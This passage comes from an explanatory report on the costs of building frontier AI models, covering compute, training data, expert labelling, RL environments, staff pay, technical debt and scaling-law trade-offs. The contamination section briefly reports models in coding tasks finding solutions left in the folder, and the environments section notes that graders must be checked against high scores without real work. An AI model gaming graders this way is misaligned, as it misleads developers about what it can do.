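On average, the AI chips made up 44% of the cost by the first method, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. Energy is a small share of the cost but can still limit a project. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary of the study, estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra needed 35 megawatts of power.

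Hardware made up 47–64% of the total development cost, energy 2–6%, and research staff 29–49%. The staff figure is the least certain. Cottier and colleagues started from the list of contributors in each model's paper and, for three of the four models, assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the model, with a plausible range of 5% to 80%. They put typical annual pay at $330,000, much of it in equity. Without equity, staff made up between a fifth and a third of the cost. The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra, whose paper lists 941 contributors, and they suspect that it is too high. They also note that Google's own chips cost it less than chips from a supplier, which raises the staff percentage.

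If the cost of the most expensive run had kept growing 2.4 times a year, it would have reached about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth seems to have been slower. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in March 2023, which means it doubled about every year. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have produced an 18-fold rise. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, had found even faster growth for the largest models. The slowdown may be partly due to secrecy, because the chart only includes runs whose cost outsiders can estimate.

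A tenfold rise from $40 million gives about $400 million, and the formula gives a roughly similar figure. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that would take 351 million chip-hours, or $960 million at $2.74 per chip-hour. If owning the chips costs half as much as renting them, as in Cottier and colleagues' data, the cost falls to $480 million.

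The computation used in training runs has grown faster than its cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training computation for frontier language models at fivefold a year. The price of each operation has fallen because chips have improved and developers have switched to number formats with fewer bits, which chips process faster.

Company budgets have grown quickly too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This spending covers far more than training runs.

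### Common errors

Most mistakes in applying the formula concern chip speed. Using the peak speed without adjusting for utilisation gives 303,000 chip-hours for the invented project, but even at 40% utilisation it would need 758,000.

Chip makers' ratings can also mislead. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, but that speed requires half the numbers in each calculation to be zero so that the chip can skip them. Ordinary training doesn't meet this condition, so the estimate here uses the speed without skipping, 9.89 × 10¹⁴. The rating for 8-bit numbers is also twice this figure, and is only appropriate for models trained in that format. Using either of the higher ratings would halve the estimate.

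For MiniMax-M2, the only model in their sample trained in 8-bit, Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵, which seems to be the rating of a slower plug-in version of the chip. Their 16-bit figure is for the faster version. This apparent mismatch has little effect on their overall result, but it would raise the estimated cost of that model by about 30%.

Errors in counting parameters can be much larger. An estimate for DeepSeek-V3 based on its total parameters instead of its active ones would be 18 times too high. It is also easy to count the same pre-training more than once. If a developer releases a base model, a chatbot and a coding assistant that all come from one pre-training run, the budget should include that run once, plus the post-training for the chatbot and the coding assistant.

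Finally, the price and the speed must be for the same chip. In September 2026, Ornn's price for Nvidia's newer B200 was $6.75 an hour, about twice that of the H100. The B200 has a peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at the same utilisation it would finish the work in 333,000 chip-hours, for $2.2 million. The H100 would have cost slightly more that month, at $2.5 million. Multiplying the B200's price by the H100's 758,000 hours would overstate the cost as $5.1 million.

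## Pricing data

Unlike a chip-hour, a page of text has no market price. A million words can cost a developer anywhere from about a dollar to several hundred thousand dollars, depending on who wrote them and on what terms. Most pre-training text is at the cheap end of that range. Post-training needs far less material, but people often have to produce it to order.

### Web text

Web pages supply most pre-training text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) says that developers have collected this text for almost nothing. Kandpal and Raffel know of no payment to the people who wrote it. Collecting the text is often free because the non-profit Common Crawl offers ready-made copies of a large part of the web.

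The developer pays to clean raw pages, which are full of menus, adverts, duplicates and other junk. Simple rules remove some of it, and a small model can then score the remaining text for quality. Suppose the invented project keeps one token in ten, so it must score 60 trillion tokens to get 6 trillion. Scoring takes about two operations per parameter per token. At 30% utilisation and $2.74 per chip-hour, a filter with 100 million parameters costs about $31,000 to run. A filter with 7 billion parameters costs $2.2 million, not much less than the $2.8 million for pre-training. Running a cheap filter first to discard most of the text, and a better one on what remains, therefore makes sense.

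A developer can reuse a cleaned collection for later models. Some of the cost recurs, because the collection gradually goes out of date and any change to the filter requires another pass over the raw text.

### The human work behind the text

Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should pay the people who wrote the text, and that this payment should be the largest cost of a language model. To estimate it, they ask what it would cost to hire people to write the same number of words from scratch:

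cost = words ÷ (30 × 60) × $3.85

The estimate assumes that a writer produces 30 words per minute, with no time for thought or research, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. Both assumptions deliberately keep the estimate low. A 70,000-word novel would cost $150. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write by this method, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing, roughly 400 times as much.

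Kandpal and Raffel applied the formula to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and compared the results with training costs, which they estimated using Cottier and colleagues' method. They summarise the data cost as 10 to 1,000 times the training cost. Their figure for GPT-4 is within that range, at 300 times, but their figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000 times. At three of the ten companies they examined, the data would have cost more than a year's revenue.

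The invented project's 6 trillion tokens are about 4.5 trillion words, at three-quarters of a word per token. The formula gives $9.6 billion, or 3,400 times the cost of pre-training. That is about 500 to 1,900 times the cost of the project's R&D compute, which is $5 million to $18 million. These ratios rise whenever computing gets cheaper, even if the amount of text stays the same.

The estimate is a reasonable lower bound on the work that went into the text, but a poor forecast of what a developer will pay, because prices depend more on bargaining and law than on hours of work. A blogger has almost no bargaining power over a single post, since other pages can take its place and a model would be hardly any worse without it. The blogger also wrote the post for other readers, so it exists whether or not an AI developer pays. The developer would have to negotiate only if the blogger had a legal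 right to refuse use of the post.

Kandpal and Raffel discuss the case against such a right. A programmer who learns from a blog post and later gets a pay rise does not owe the blogger a share. Some people argue that training a model is similar and counts as fair use, which in US copyright law permits certain uses without the owner's consent. Kandpal and Raffel also report the worry that compulsory payment would leave only the richest companies able to train large models. None of this refutes their moral claim about what developers ought to pay, but an estimator who budgeted $9.6 billion today would be badly wrong.

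### Licensed text

Developers pay for permission to use some large archives whose owners can refuse it. OpenAI has signed agreements with Reddit, *The Atlantic* and Vox Media, among others. The parties seldom publish the price, so a buyer usually has to ask for a quote. Licences can also expire. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with the picture agency Shutterstock, for example, runs for six years. Whether a licence is a one-time cost depends on whether it covers later models and whether a model trained under it may stay in use after the licence ends.

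Text in the public domain or under a permissive licence is free of charge. Kandpal and Raffel list collections of such text with hundreds of billions to trillions of words. They also cite research in which models could be trained on the same text four times with little loss of quality. The invented project might therefore need only 1.5 trillion tokens of cleared text, although such collections cover fewer subjects than the open web.

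### The Anthropic settlement

The best public price for the use of books comes from a lawsuit. In 2024, three authors sued Anthropic over the books it had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The two sides then settled for $1.5 billion.

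On 20 July 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), approved a payment of $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed works, or about $3,000 each. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the amount left after lawyers' fees and other expenses at $1.378 billion, or $3,127 for each claimed work. The sum per work rose slightly despite these deductions because the owners of unclaimed works get no share.

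The amount has little to do with how long the works took to write. US law allows damages of $200 to $150,000 per work, or $96 million to $72 billion for the whole list. The parties settled on about four times the most common award, $750. Each work gets an equal share regardless of length. The authors had a reason to accept, since the court noted that they would have received nothing if they had lost at trial. For a 70,000-word novel, the amount is 20 times Kandpal and Raffel's estimate.

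The $3,000 settles only claims about Anthropic's past copying of the listed books as training material, so it is not the price of a licence. Authors can still sue over what Anthropic's models produce, and over anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025. The settlement also sets no precedent, as The Next Web notes in *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports Alsup's view that developers may train on legally purchased books, but that view does not bind other judges. There are dozens of similar cases, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

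If that view prevails, obtaining books lawfully is cheap. At an assumed $20 a copy, buying every work on the list would have cost $9.6 million, less than 1% of the settlement, plus the cost of scanning.

The case also gives an idea of the cost of finding the people to pay. The court put the administrator's expenses at about $15 million, or $31 per work, even though these were books with registered owners. Kandpal and Raffel's formula yields $4 for a typical blog post, and most web pages do not name their author in machine-readable form, so finding the author could easily cost more than the payment.

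### Expert examples and ratings

For post-training, specialists write example answers, rate the model's answers, or write grading rubrics. The developer pays for their hours and usually for an agency that recruits and supervises them.

In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and $170 in another specialist field. Developers pay more than this because agencies add a margin. Mercor, one of the largest agencies, passes about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so at its average margin it would charge a developer about $600 for an hour of a $400 lawyer's work. If the lawyer produces 1,000 finished words an hour, the developer pays 60 cents a word, 280 times what Kandpal and Raffel assume.

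The Mercor figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) retells The Information's report in Chinese. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it ($560 million) from companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models). The article also reports that revenue grew 70% over a year and that the half-year total exceeded revenue for all of 2025. Both could be true only if sales fell by at least 30% from the first half of 2025 to the second, so the growth rate is best ignored.

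Mercor has several large competitors, including Surge and Scale AI, so total spending on data must be well above $560 million. That is still small compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Investors expect the data business to grow. In November, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026).

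A developer can reuse expert examples, but a stronger model learns little from answers it could already have written. Each generation of models therefore tends to need new examples from more specialised and more expensive people. Relying on a single agency can also cause delays. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

### Training environments

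A training environment is where a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning, such as a copy of a shopping website or a folder of code. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores the attempt. The developer pays engineers to build the environment, specialists to think up the tasks, and both to check that the model can't get a high score without doing the task.

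Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare cases of $20,000 for complex software work. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Sellers charge four to five times as much for exclusive material.

According to SemiAnalysis, copies of websites cost about $20,000 each and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, which would come to several million dollars. A good copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. These are one-time purchases, and one copy can serve hundreds of tasks.

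Tasks eventually stop being useful for training as models improve, so a developer who trains a better model next year will need harder ones. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, and a model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3% at the start, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reaches about 70%.

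Cheap tasks can cost more than expensive ones once faults and computation are counted. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each task. Suppose that half of all $200 tasks are faulty, but only a tenth of $1,000 tasks, and that nobody notices before training. Each sound task then costs $5,200 if developers buy the $200 tasks and about $3,800 if they buy the $1,000 ones. Mechanize has an interest in a high estimate, though, and if computation cost only $200 per task, the cheaper tasks would also cost less per sound task.

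Estimates of total spending differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If spending started at $50 million, that growth would bring it to $150 million to $250 million. The lower estimate is the safer assumption, because discussions of a sum are weak evidence that it was later spent.

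### Synthetic data

Developers can also generate the text with a model, paying for computation and for checking the result. The computation for a million tokens costs 92 cents with a 30-billion-parameter model, assuming two operations per parameter per token and 5% utilisation of chips that rent for $2.74 an hour. Kandpal and Raffel's formula gives about $1,600 for the same amount of human writing.

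Synthetic text is cheap per token, but developers use so much of it that the cost adds up. Two trillion tokens would cost the invented project $1.8 million. The Olmo 3 team used more chip-hours on synthetic data than on its final runs.

Having a model write a small, specialised dataset costs very little. *LLM2LLM* (2024) used a commercial model to write extra practice problems for a smaller model that was learning school mathematics. The most expensive set of problems cost $3.64. Training and testing the smaller model took 14.5 hours on four chips, which would cost $58 even at $1 per chip-hour.

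Developers can reuse the text for any number of models, though they will want to replace it when a better generator becomes available. If another company owns the generator, they should also check that its terms allow this use.

### A data budget for the invented project

The quantities in this table are assumptions, and the prices are those given above. The expert rates include the agency's share, which raises them from $170 an hour to about $255.

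| Item | Quantity | Cost | When the developer pays again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering web text | 60 trillion tokens | $0.03–2.2 million | New crawl or new filter |
| Expert examples | 10,000 hours at $255–600 | $2.6–6.0 million | Stronger model or new subject |
| Website copies | 10 at $20,000 | $0.2 million | New or redesigned site |
| Tasks | 2,000 at $200–2,000 | $0.4–4.0 million | When the model has mastered them |
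| Synthetic text | 2 trillion tokens | $1.8 million | Better generator |

The total is $5 million to $14 million, about as much as the project's R&D compute costs. It excludes rights and the developer's own staff. A team could spend much less by using published datasets for post-training or by accepting a smaller range of skills. A larger model can also make up for some missing data, but it needs more computation.

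### How data budgets go wrong

The most common omission is probably the work needed to make data usable after it arrives. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many sellers use an AI model to make copies of websites that have too many bugs to be useful. Others described the effort needed to ensure that contractors do the work themselves instead of asking a chatbot. Signs of faulty material are tasks that no model or second person can solve, or a large share of rejected items in the first delivery. A small paid trial will show what share is rejected, and the budget should then use the price per accepted item.

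Contamination is harder to spot because it makes results look better. If the training text contains a test's questions, or close copies, a model can score well from memory. The usual sign is a much higher score on a published test than on new questions of the same difficulty. Searching the training text for test questions costs little before training. After training, the developer needs a new test, and 500 questions at two hours each would cost $255,000 at the lower expert rate. Answers can also leak into environments. In some coding tasks, models have found the solution in later versions of the program that the builders left in the folder. A sudden jump in the success rate is a reason to read the model's attempts.

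A dataset with no record of where each document came from and on what terms is an early warning of rights problems, which may surface only after the model is on sale. No reliable method exists for removing a book from a trained model, so a developer who loses the right to use one may have to repeat the training. For the invented project, pre-training alone would cost $2.8 million. Damages can be far larger. Anthropic is paying its settlement in four instalments, with the last due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals. That is more than three years after the authors sued.

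## Pricing people, knowledge and software

The data budget for the invented project leaves out the developer's own staff, who can cost as much as the computing power. Their cost depends mostly on where the team works and whether the budget counts company shares as pay.

### What developers pay

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) calculates that this was $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. The calculation seems to use the headcount at the end of the quarter, which was about 5,300 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The company was growing fast, so its average headcount during the quarter was lower than that, and the cost per employee was somewhat higher than Kabir's figure.

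Most of this pay is in shares. Staff cost Anthropic $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026. Share awards made up at least $1.9 billion of that, because they had risen by that amount from a year earlier. They made up at most $2.3 billion, which is the difference between the company's operating result and its adjusted operating result, which leaves out share awards and some other non-cash costs. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. That leaves $0.84 billion to $1.25 billion for salaries and other staff costs. At an annual rate, this is $320,000 to $470,000 for each of the 5,300 people employed in September, and probably more, because the company had fewer employees in the first half.

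OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited by Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the awards at 46.2% of revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies before they went public. Salaries and bonuses are additional. Some researchers and engineers received one-time bonuses of several million dollars, according to CTech.

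MiniMax pays its staff much less. The company had 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74% of them in research and development, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Epoch AI found staff costs of $48 million in the company's accounts for the first nine months of that year, or about $166,000 per person per year including shares. That is an eighth of Anthropic's average. But MiniMax outsources data labelling and content moderation, as ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* notes, so some of its labour costs appear under other headings.

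These averages cover everyone at a company, including sales and office staff as well as researchers. They give a rough idea of what a team costs, but not of how much pay a particular specialist will ask for.

### Counting shares as a cost

The next table compares staff costs with total operating costs, which include serving customers.

| Company and period | Staff | All operating costs | Staff share |
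|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $3.15 billion | $17.0 billion | 19% |
| The same, without share awards | $0.84–1.25 billion | $14.7–15.1 billion | 6–8% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $48 million | $314 million | 15% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $72 million | $312 million | 23% |

Including stock awards more than doubles staff's share of costs at Anthropic. All these percentages are below the 29–49% that Cottier and colleagues found, partly because their total covers only model development. Comparing staff costs with R&D compute alone gives 25% for MiniMax and 28% for Z.ai.

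A forecast of when a company will run out of money can leave out the shares it gives employees, because they use no cash. But an estimate of the full cost of the work should include them, because they leave the existing owners with a smaller part of the company, and because an employer without sought-after shares may have to offer cash instead.

Companies often publish an "adjusted" result that excludes share awards. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a loss of $1.87 billion for the year and an adjusted loss of $251 million. The adjustment also removes listing expenses and a paper loss on financial liabilities, so the gap between the two figures is a poor measure of pay.

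### A team for the invented project

*No Second Run* (2026), by SII and Xinxu AI, describes how a newly formed team trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months. The model activates only 3 billion parameters for each token, so it needed about a fifth as much computation as the invented model. As a guide to the roles, the project had separate teams for data, infrastructure, training and evaluation, and it left most of the post-training for a later release. The invented project also needs post-training, security and operations. The staff numbers below are assumptions.

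| Role | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 | Collecting, filtering and mixing text; managing outside experts |
| Infrastructure | 4 | Keeping the chips busy; repairing the training software |
| Pre-training | 3 | Choosing settings; running experiments; watching the main run |
| Post-training | 3 | Preparing examples and tasks; reinforcement learning |
| Evaluation | 2 | Building tests; checking for contamination |
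| Security and operations | 2 | Protecting the model and data; preparing the release |
| Management and legal | 1 | Budget, contracts and licences |

The bill for employing 20 people for a year depends heavily on their pay. The figures in the last column are based on a combined cost of $10 million to $32 million for computing power and data.

| Yearly cost per person | Basis | Team for one year | Share of project cost |
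|---|---|---|---|
| $166,000 | MiniMax's average, with shares | $3.3 million | 9–25% |
| $400,000 | Roughly Anthropic's cash cost | $8.0 million | 20–44% |
| $1.28 million | Anthropic's average, with shares | $25.6 million | 44–72% |

The middle row suits a team that is based in a high-wage country and offers few shares. It omits the cost of recruitment and the months before a newcomer is fully productive. Suppose recruiting someone costs $80,000, and for the first four months the newcomer works at half speed and a colleague spends a day a week helping. The employer loses two months of the newcomer's work and 0.8 months of the colleague's. The first year then costs $480,000 and yields 9.2 months of work, or $52,000 per month instead of $33,000 based on salary alone.

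If half the team is new, recruitment adds $0.8 million and making up the lost work adds another $0.9 million, bringing the total to $9.7 million. The delay also limits how much late hiring can speed up a project. A fast-growing company incurs these costs continuously. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its staff in September 2026 had been there for less than two years.

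### Published knowledge

Developers pay staff partly for knowing which text to keep, which settings work, and what to do when a run goes wrong. Much of this knowledge is available for free. For example, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, names three recurring faults and describes the monitoring that caught them early. One fault affects models divided into parts called experts, only some of which work on each token. An expert can stop contributing even while the statistics on how tokens are distributed look healthy. With this monitoring in place, the pre-training run had only one loss spike, a sudden jump in the training error.

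Skipping the data that triggers a loss spike may not fix the underlying instability. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the developers of PaLM, a large Google model, dealt with about 20 spikes by going back to a copy saved about 100 steps before each one and skipping the data that had triggered it. But *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that skipping the data only postpones the next failure by a few steps, because the instability is already in the model.

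Experience from one model may not hold for the next, even within the same organisation. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the vast majority of spikes in the K2 Team's earlier model came in the first 40% of training. For the 32-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon*, only 52% came that early, so staff who relaxed after that point would have missed almost half of them. This is likely because the team gradually reduced the size of the parameter adjustments in the earlier run but kept it at its peak in the later one.

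### What a rival's product gives away

A competitor's product proves that something is possible, so other developers don't have to wonder whether to try. Its speed and price give some indication of the model's size, and other developers can train their own models on its answers. If the developer releases the parameters, anyone can also see the model's exact size and design.

A model's parameters do not show the failed attempts or most of the data choices behind it. The training text for the SII and Xinxu AI model came in 1,053 subsets, and the training software went through more than 130 versions, but outsiders know this only because the team published it. Anyone who copies the design still has to find out which of its features matter.

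### Know-how that only experienced people have

Diagnosing a failing run is hard to learn from a paper because the symptom often appears far from the cause. In the second pilot run described in *No Second Run*, the average measure of how evenly the model spread tokens among its experts looked normal, but two layers were badly out of balance. The team traced another balance problem to a change in the infrastructure code that interacted with the training settings. The staff who watched the training figures and the staff who changed the code each had only part of the evidence.

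*No Second Run* argues that the bottleneck in such a project is institutional memory, because teams waste time investigating questions that colleagues settled weeks earlier. The team kept a shared record of changes, test results and failed ideas, which AI agents searched for likely causes of problems. In about a month, this helped the team solve five problems that involved several teams.

The average score on 22 tests after one trillion tokens of training rose from 47.8 in the first pilot to 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The diagnoses cannot account for all of this gain, since the team also changed the data and the training recipe. The two pilots that produced these lessons used four trillion tokens in total, a third as many as the main run.

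People with this kind of know-how are paid extremely well because there are few of them and because their knowledge is worth more when the computing budget is larger. Few people have the experience because only a handful of companies carry out the largest runs. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, some of it on serving customers. Saving 1% of that would be worth $89 million in half a year. In the invented project, saving 1% of R&D compute is worth only $50,000 to $180,000, so it would not make sense for a small team to try to match the highest pay.

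Unlike a chip-hour, knowledge isn't used up. A team can apply the same settings to ten models while another team uses them too. The cost of finding those settings is a system cost that should be spread over all the models, although the K2 example shows that the knowledge can go out of date. But an expert's working hours are limited, and one person can't watch ten runs at once. Writing down what the expert knows makes part of it available without the expert.

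There is weak evidence that experience matters less than salaries suggest. A new team, using published methods and AI agents, produced a model that beat two well-known open models of the same size on tests of base models. The evidence is weak because a new team may have experienced members.

### A billion-dollar hire

Meta's recruitment of AI researchers is the best-known case of hiring for know-how. According to Kabir, one researcher received a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left in September 2026 after a year. The package's reported value is more than it would have cost to rent the chips for Grok 4's training run.

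The headline sum probably overstates what Meta paid. Such packages usually consist largely of shares that the employee receives over several years, and someone who leaves early normally gives up the rest. A budget should therefore count what the company will hand over each year and allow for a key person leaving, since the company would lose that person's future work and any knowledge that colleagues have not learned.

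### Software as inherited capital

No developer writes all the software for a new model. Open frameworks such as PyTorch handle the arithmetic of training, and a developer can skip pre-training by starting from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Starting from one of similar quality would save the invented project its $2.8 million pre-training run and most of the experiments for it. The developer then has to accept that model's training data, weaknesses and licence terms.

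Internal tools are capital too. SII and Xinxu AI built six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages before they could train anything. A company that already has such pipelines can reuse them for its next model, while a newcomer has to count their full cost toward its first.

Whether a tool is worth improving depends on how much it will be used. Suppose an engineer costs $400,000 a year and could raise chip utilisation from 30% to 35% with a year's work. The same training would then take 14% fewer chip-hours. This saves $0.4 million on the final pre-training run alone, which only just covers the engineer's cost. If the gain applies to all the project's R&D compute, it saves $0.7 million to $2.6 million.

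### Technical debt

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, explains why the model is a small part of a working system. The system also needs software to collect and check data, manage machines, answer users and monitor the results. The paper suggests that a mature system might be at most 5% learning code and at least 95% glue code, which connects general-purpose packages to everything else. The figures are illustrative, but they led the team to conclude that writing a clean tool from scratch can be cheaper than adapting a free package.

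Technical debt is the future work that a shortcut creates. AI systems accumulate it easily because their parts depend on each other in ways that are hard to see. Sculley and colleagues summed this up as "changing anything changes everything". A new data filter, for instance, can alter the model's behaviour on subjects that seem unrelated to it. Old experimental code is also a danger. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code started running again.

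AI assistants now write much of the new code, which makes shortcuts cheaper. Suppose an assistant helps an engineer finish a tool in one month instead of three, saving $67,000. If the tool is harder to maintain and takes an extra tenth of an engineer's time, it costs $40,000 more each year, which cancels the saving after 20 months. The shortcut is still worthwhile for a tool that the team will discard after one project.

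Researchers have begun to measure this debt. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examined 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 software projects and tracked whether the problems they introduced remained in the latest version. It concludes that coding assistants bring hidden maintenance costs and that developers need stronger quality checks. Finding debt in AI-written code does not prove that people would have left less of it. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) offers a method for comparing human-written and AI-written code as a project develops. Until such comparisons show which leaves more debt, a budget that assumes savings from AI coding should keep its allowance for review and maintenance.

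### Costs that budgets leave out

Free software still needs paid engineers, though many estimates price it at zero. The infrastructure group in the invented project may pay no licence fees, but its four engineers cost $1.6 million a year, more than half as much as the pre-training run. Open-source licences also carry legal risk. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax warned investors that courts have not yet interpreted many of these licences and could read unexpected conditions into them. Checking the licences before training takes a lawyer a few days, whereas replacing a base model afterwards means repeating all the work built on it.

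Cost estimates also often omit staff for evaluation, security and operations, because descriptions of how a model learned don't cover their work. The invented team has four such people, who also cost $1.6 million a year. Leaving out evaluation is a false economy, because without it nobody knows whether the experiments are improving the model.

Running the system after release also takes staff. A service that needs someone on duty at all hours takes at least 4.2 full-time people, since each works about 40 of the week's 168 hours. The two people in the team table could prepare a release but not run a round-the-clock service.

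## Trading data, model size, algorithms and computing power for one another

So far the plan for the invented project has been to train a model with 30 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. Other plans would produce an equally good model at a different price. For example, a developer could train a larger model on less text, or use a better algorithm that needs less computation. To find the cheapest plan, a developer needs the price of each input and a formula that relates the model's quality to the inputs.

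### The scaling law

Developers usually measure the quality of a base model by its loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Lower is better. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one. The best known comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a language model called Chinchilla:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Doubling N or D reduces the corresponding penalty by a little over a fifth.

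DeepMind's published values for this formula were wrong because its fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and b = 0.3658. The correction lowers the estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters for a computing budget from about 70 to about 20, the ratio DeepMind actually used for Chinchilla.

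With the new values, the loss for the invented project is:

1.817 + 0.109 + 0.044 = 1.971 (rounded)

This means the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 14%. With unlimited parameters and text, that average would be about 16%.

### Equal quality with less text

If the project can get only half as much text, the text penalty rises from 0.044 to 0.057, and the size penalty has to fall by the same amount to keep the loss at 1.971. That takes 43 billion parameters, 1.4 times as many as before. The table repeats the calculation for smaller amounts of text and gives the cost of pre-training at 30% utilisation and $2.74 per chip-hour. The last column adds what the text would cost at 92 cents per million tokens, the price worked out above for synthetic text.

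| Tokens | Parameters needed | Pre-training | Pre-training and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | 30 billion | $2.8 million | $8.3 million |
| 3 trillion | 43 billion (1.4 times) | $2.0 million | $4.7 million |
| 1.5 trillion | 73 billion (2.4 times) | $1.7 million | $3.1 million |
| 750 billion | 176 billion (5.9 times) | $2.0 million | $2.7 million |
| 375 billion | 1.04 trillion (35 times) | $6.0 million | $6.4 million |
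| 188 billion | No size is enough | – | – |

A larger model can easily make up for less text at first, but eventually no model is large enough. The first halving of the text takes 13 billion extra parameters, while the halving from 750 to 375 billion tokens takes almost 900 billion. At about 200 billion tokens, the text penalty alone reaches 0.154, the total the target allows for both penalties, so even an infinitely large model would miss the target.

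The two exponents are almost equal, so the formula behaves like a standard production function with an elasticity of substitution of about 1/(1 + 0.36), or 0.74. An elasticity below 1 means that neither input can fully replace the other.

The cheapest row is the one with 1.5 trillion tokens if text is free, but the one with 750 billion if text costs 92 cents per million tokens. In general, a mix is cheapest when the last dollar spent on each input lowers the loss by the same amount. The original plan doesn't meet this condition when text is free, because adding 1% to either the parameters or the text raises the cost of training by about $28,000, but the extra parameters lower the loss more than twice as much as the extra text does.

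If text is free, the cheapest plan is to train a model with about 77 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. This costs $1.1 million less than the original plan, which uses 200 tokens per parameter. Developers still choose plans like the original because smaller models are cheaper to serve. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, some leading models are trained up to 100 times beyond the Chinchilla optimum for this reason.

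### How far to trust the example

These figures are illustrative and based on older models. DeepMind's runs used at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and the hypothetical project has 12 times as many tokens. Better-filtered text would also change the figures.

The point at which substitution stops is especially uncertain. It is about a sixteenth of the text using DeepMind's original values, about a thirtieth using Besiroglu and colleagues' values, and about a sixtieth using a newer fit to the same experiments in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026). The formula itself may also need to change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that couples the two penalties instead of adding them. This version had smaller errors in most tests, and in one test it reduced the error of predictions far outside the fitted range by more than four-fifths.

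Under all three sets of values, replacing text gets harder and eventually becomes impossible, but the point where it becomes impossible differs by a factor of four. A developer planning to use much less text should therefore first fit a scaling law to small training runs on its own data.

### Repeating the text

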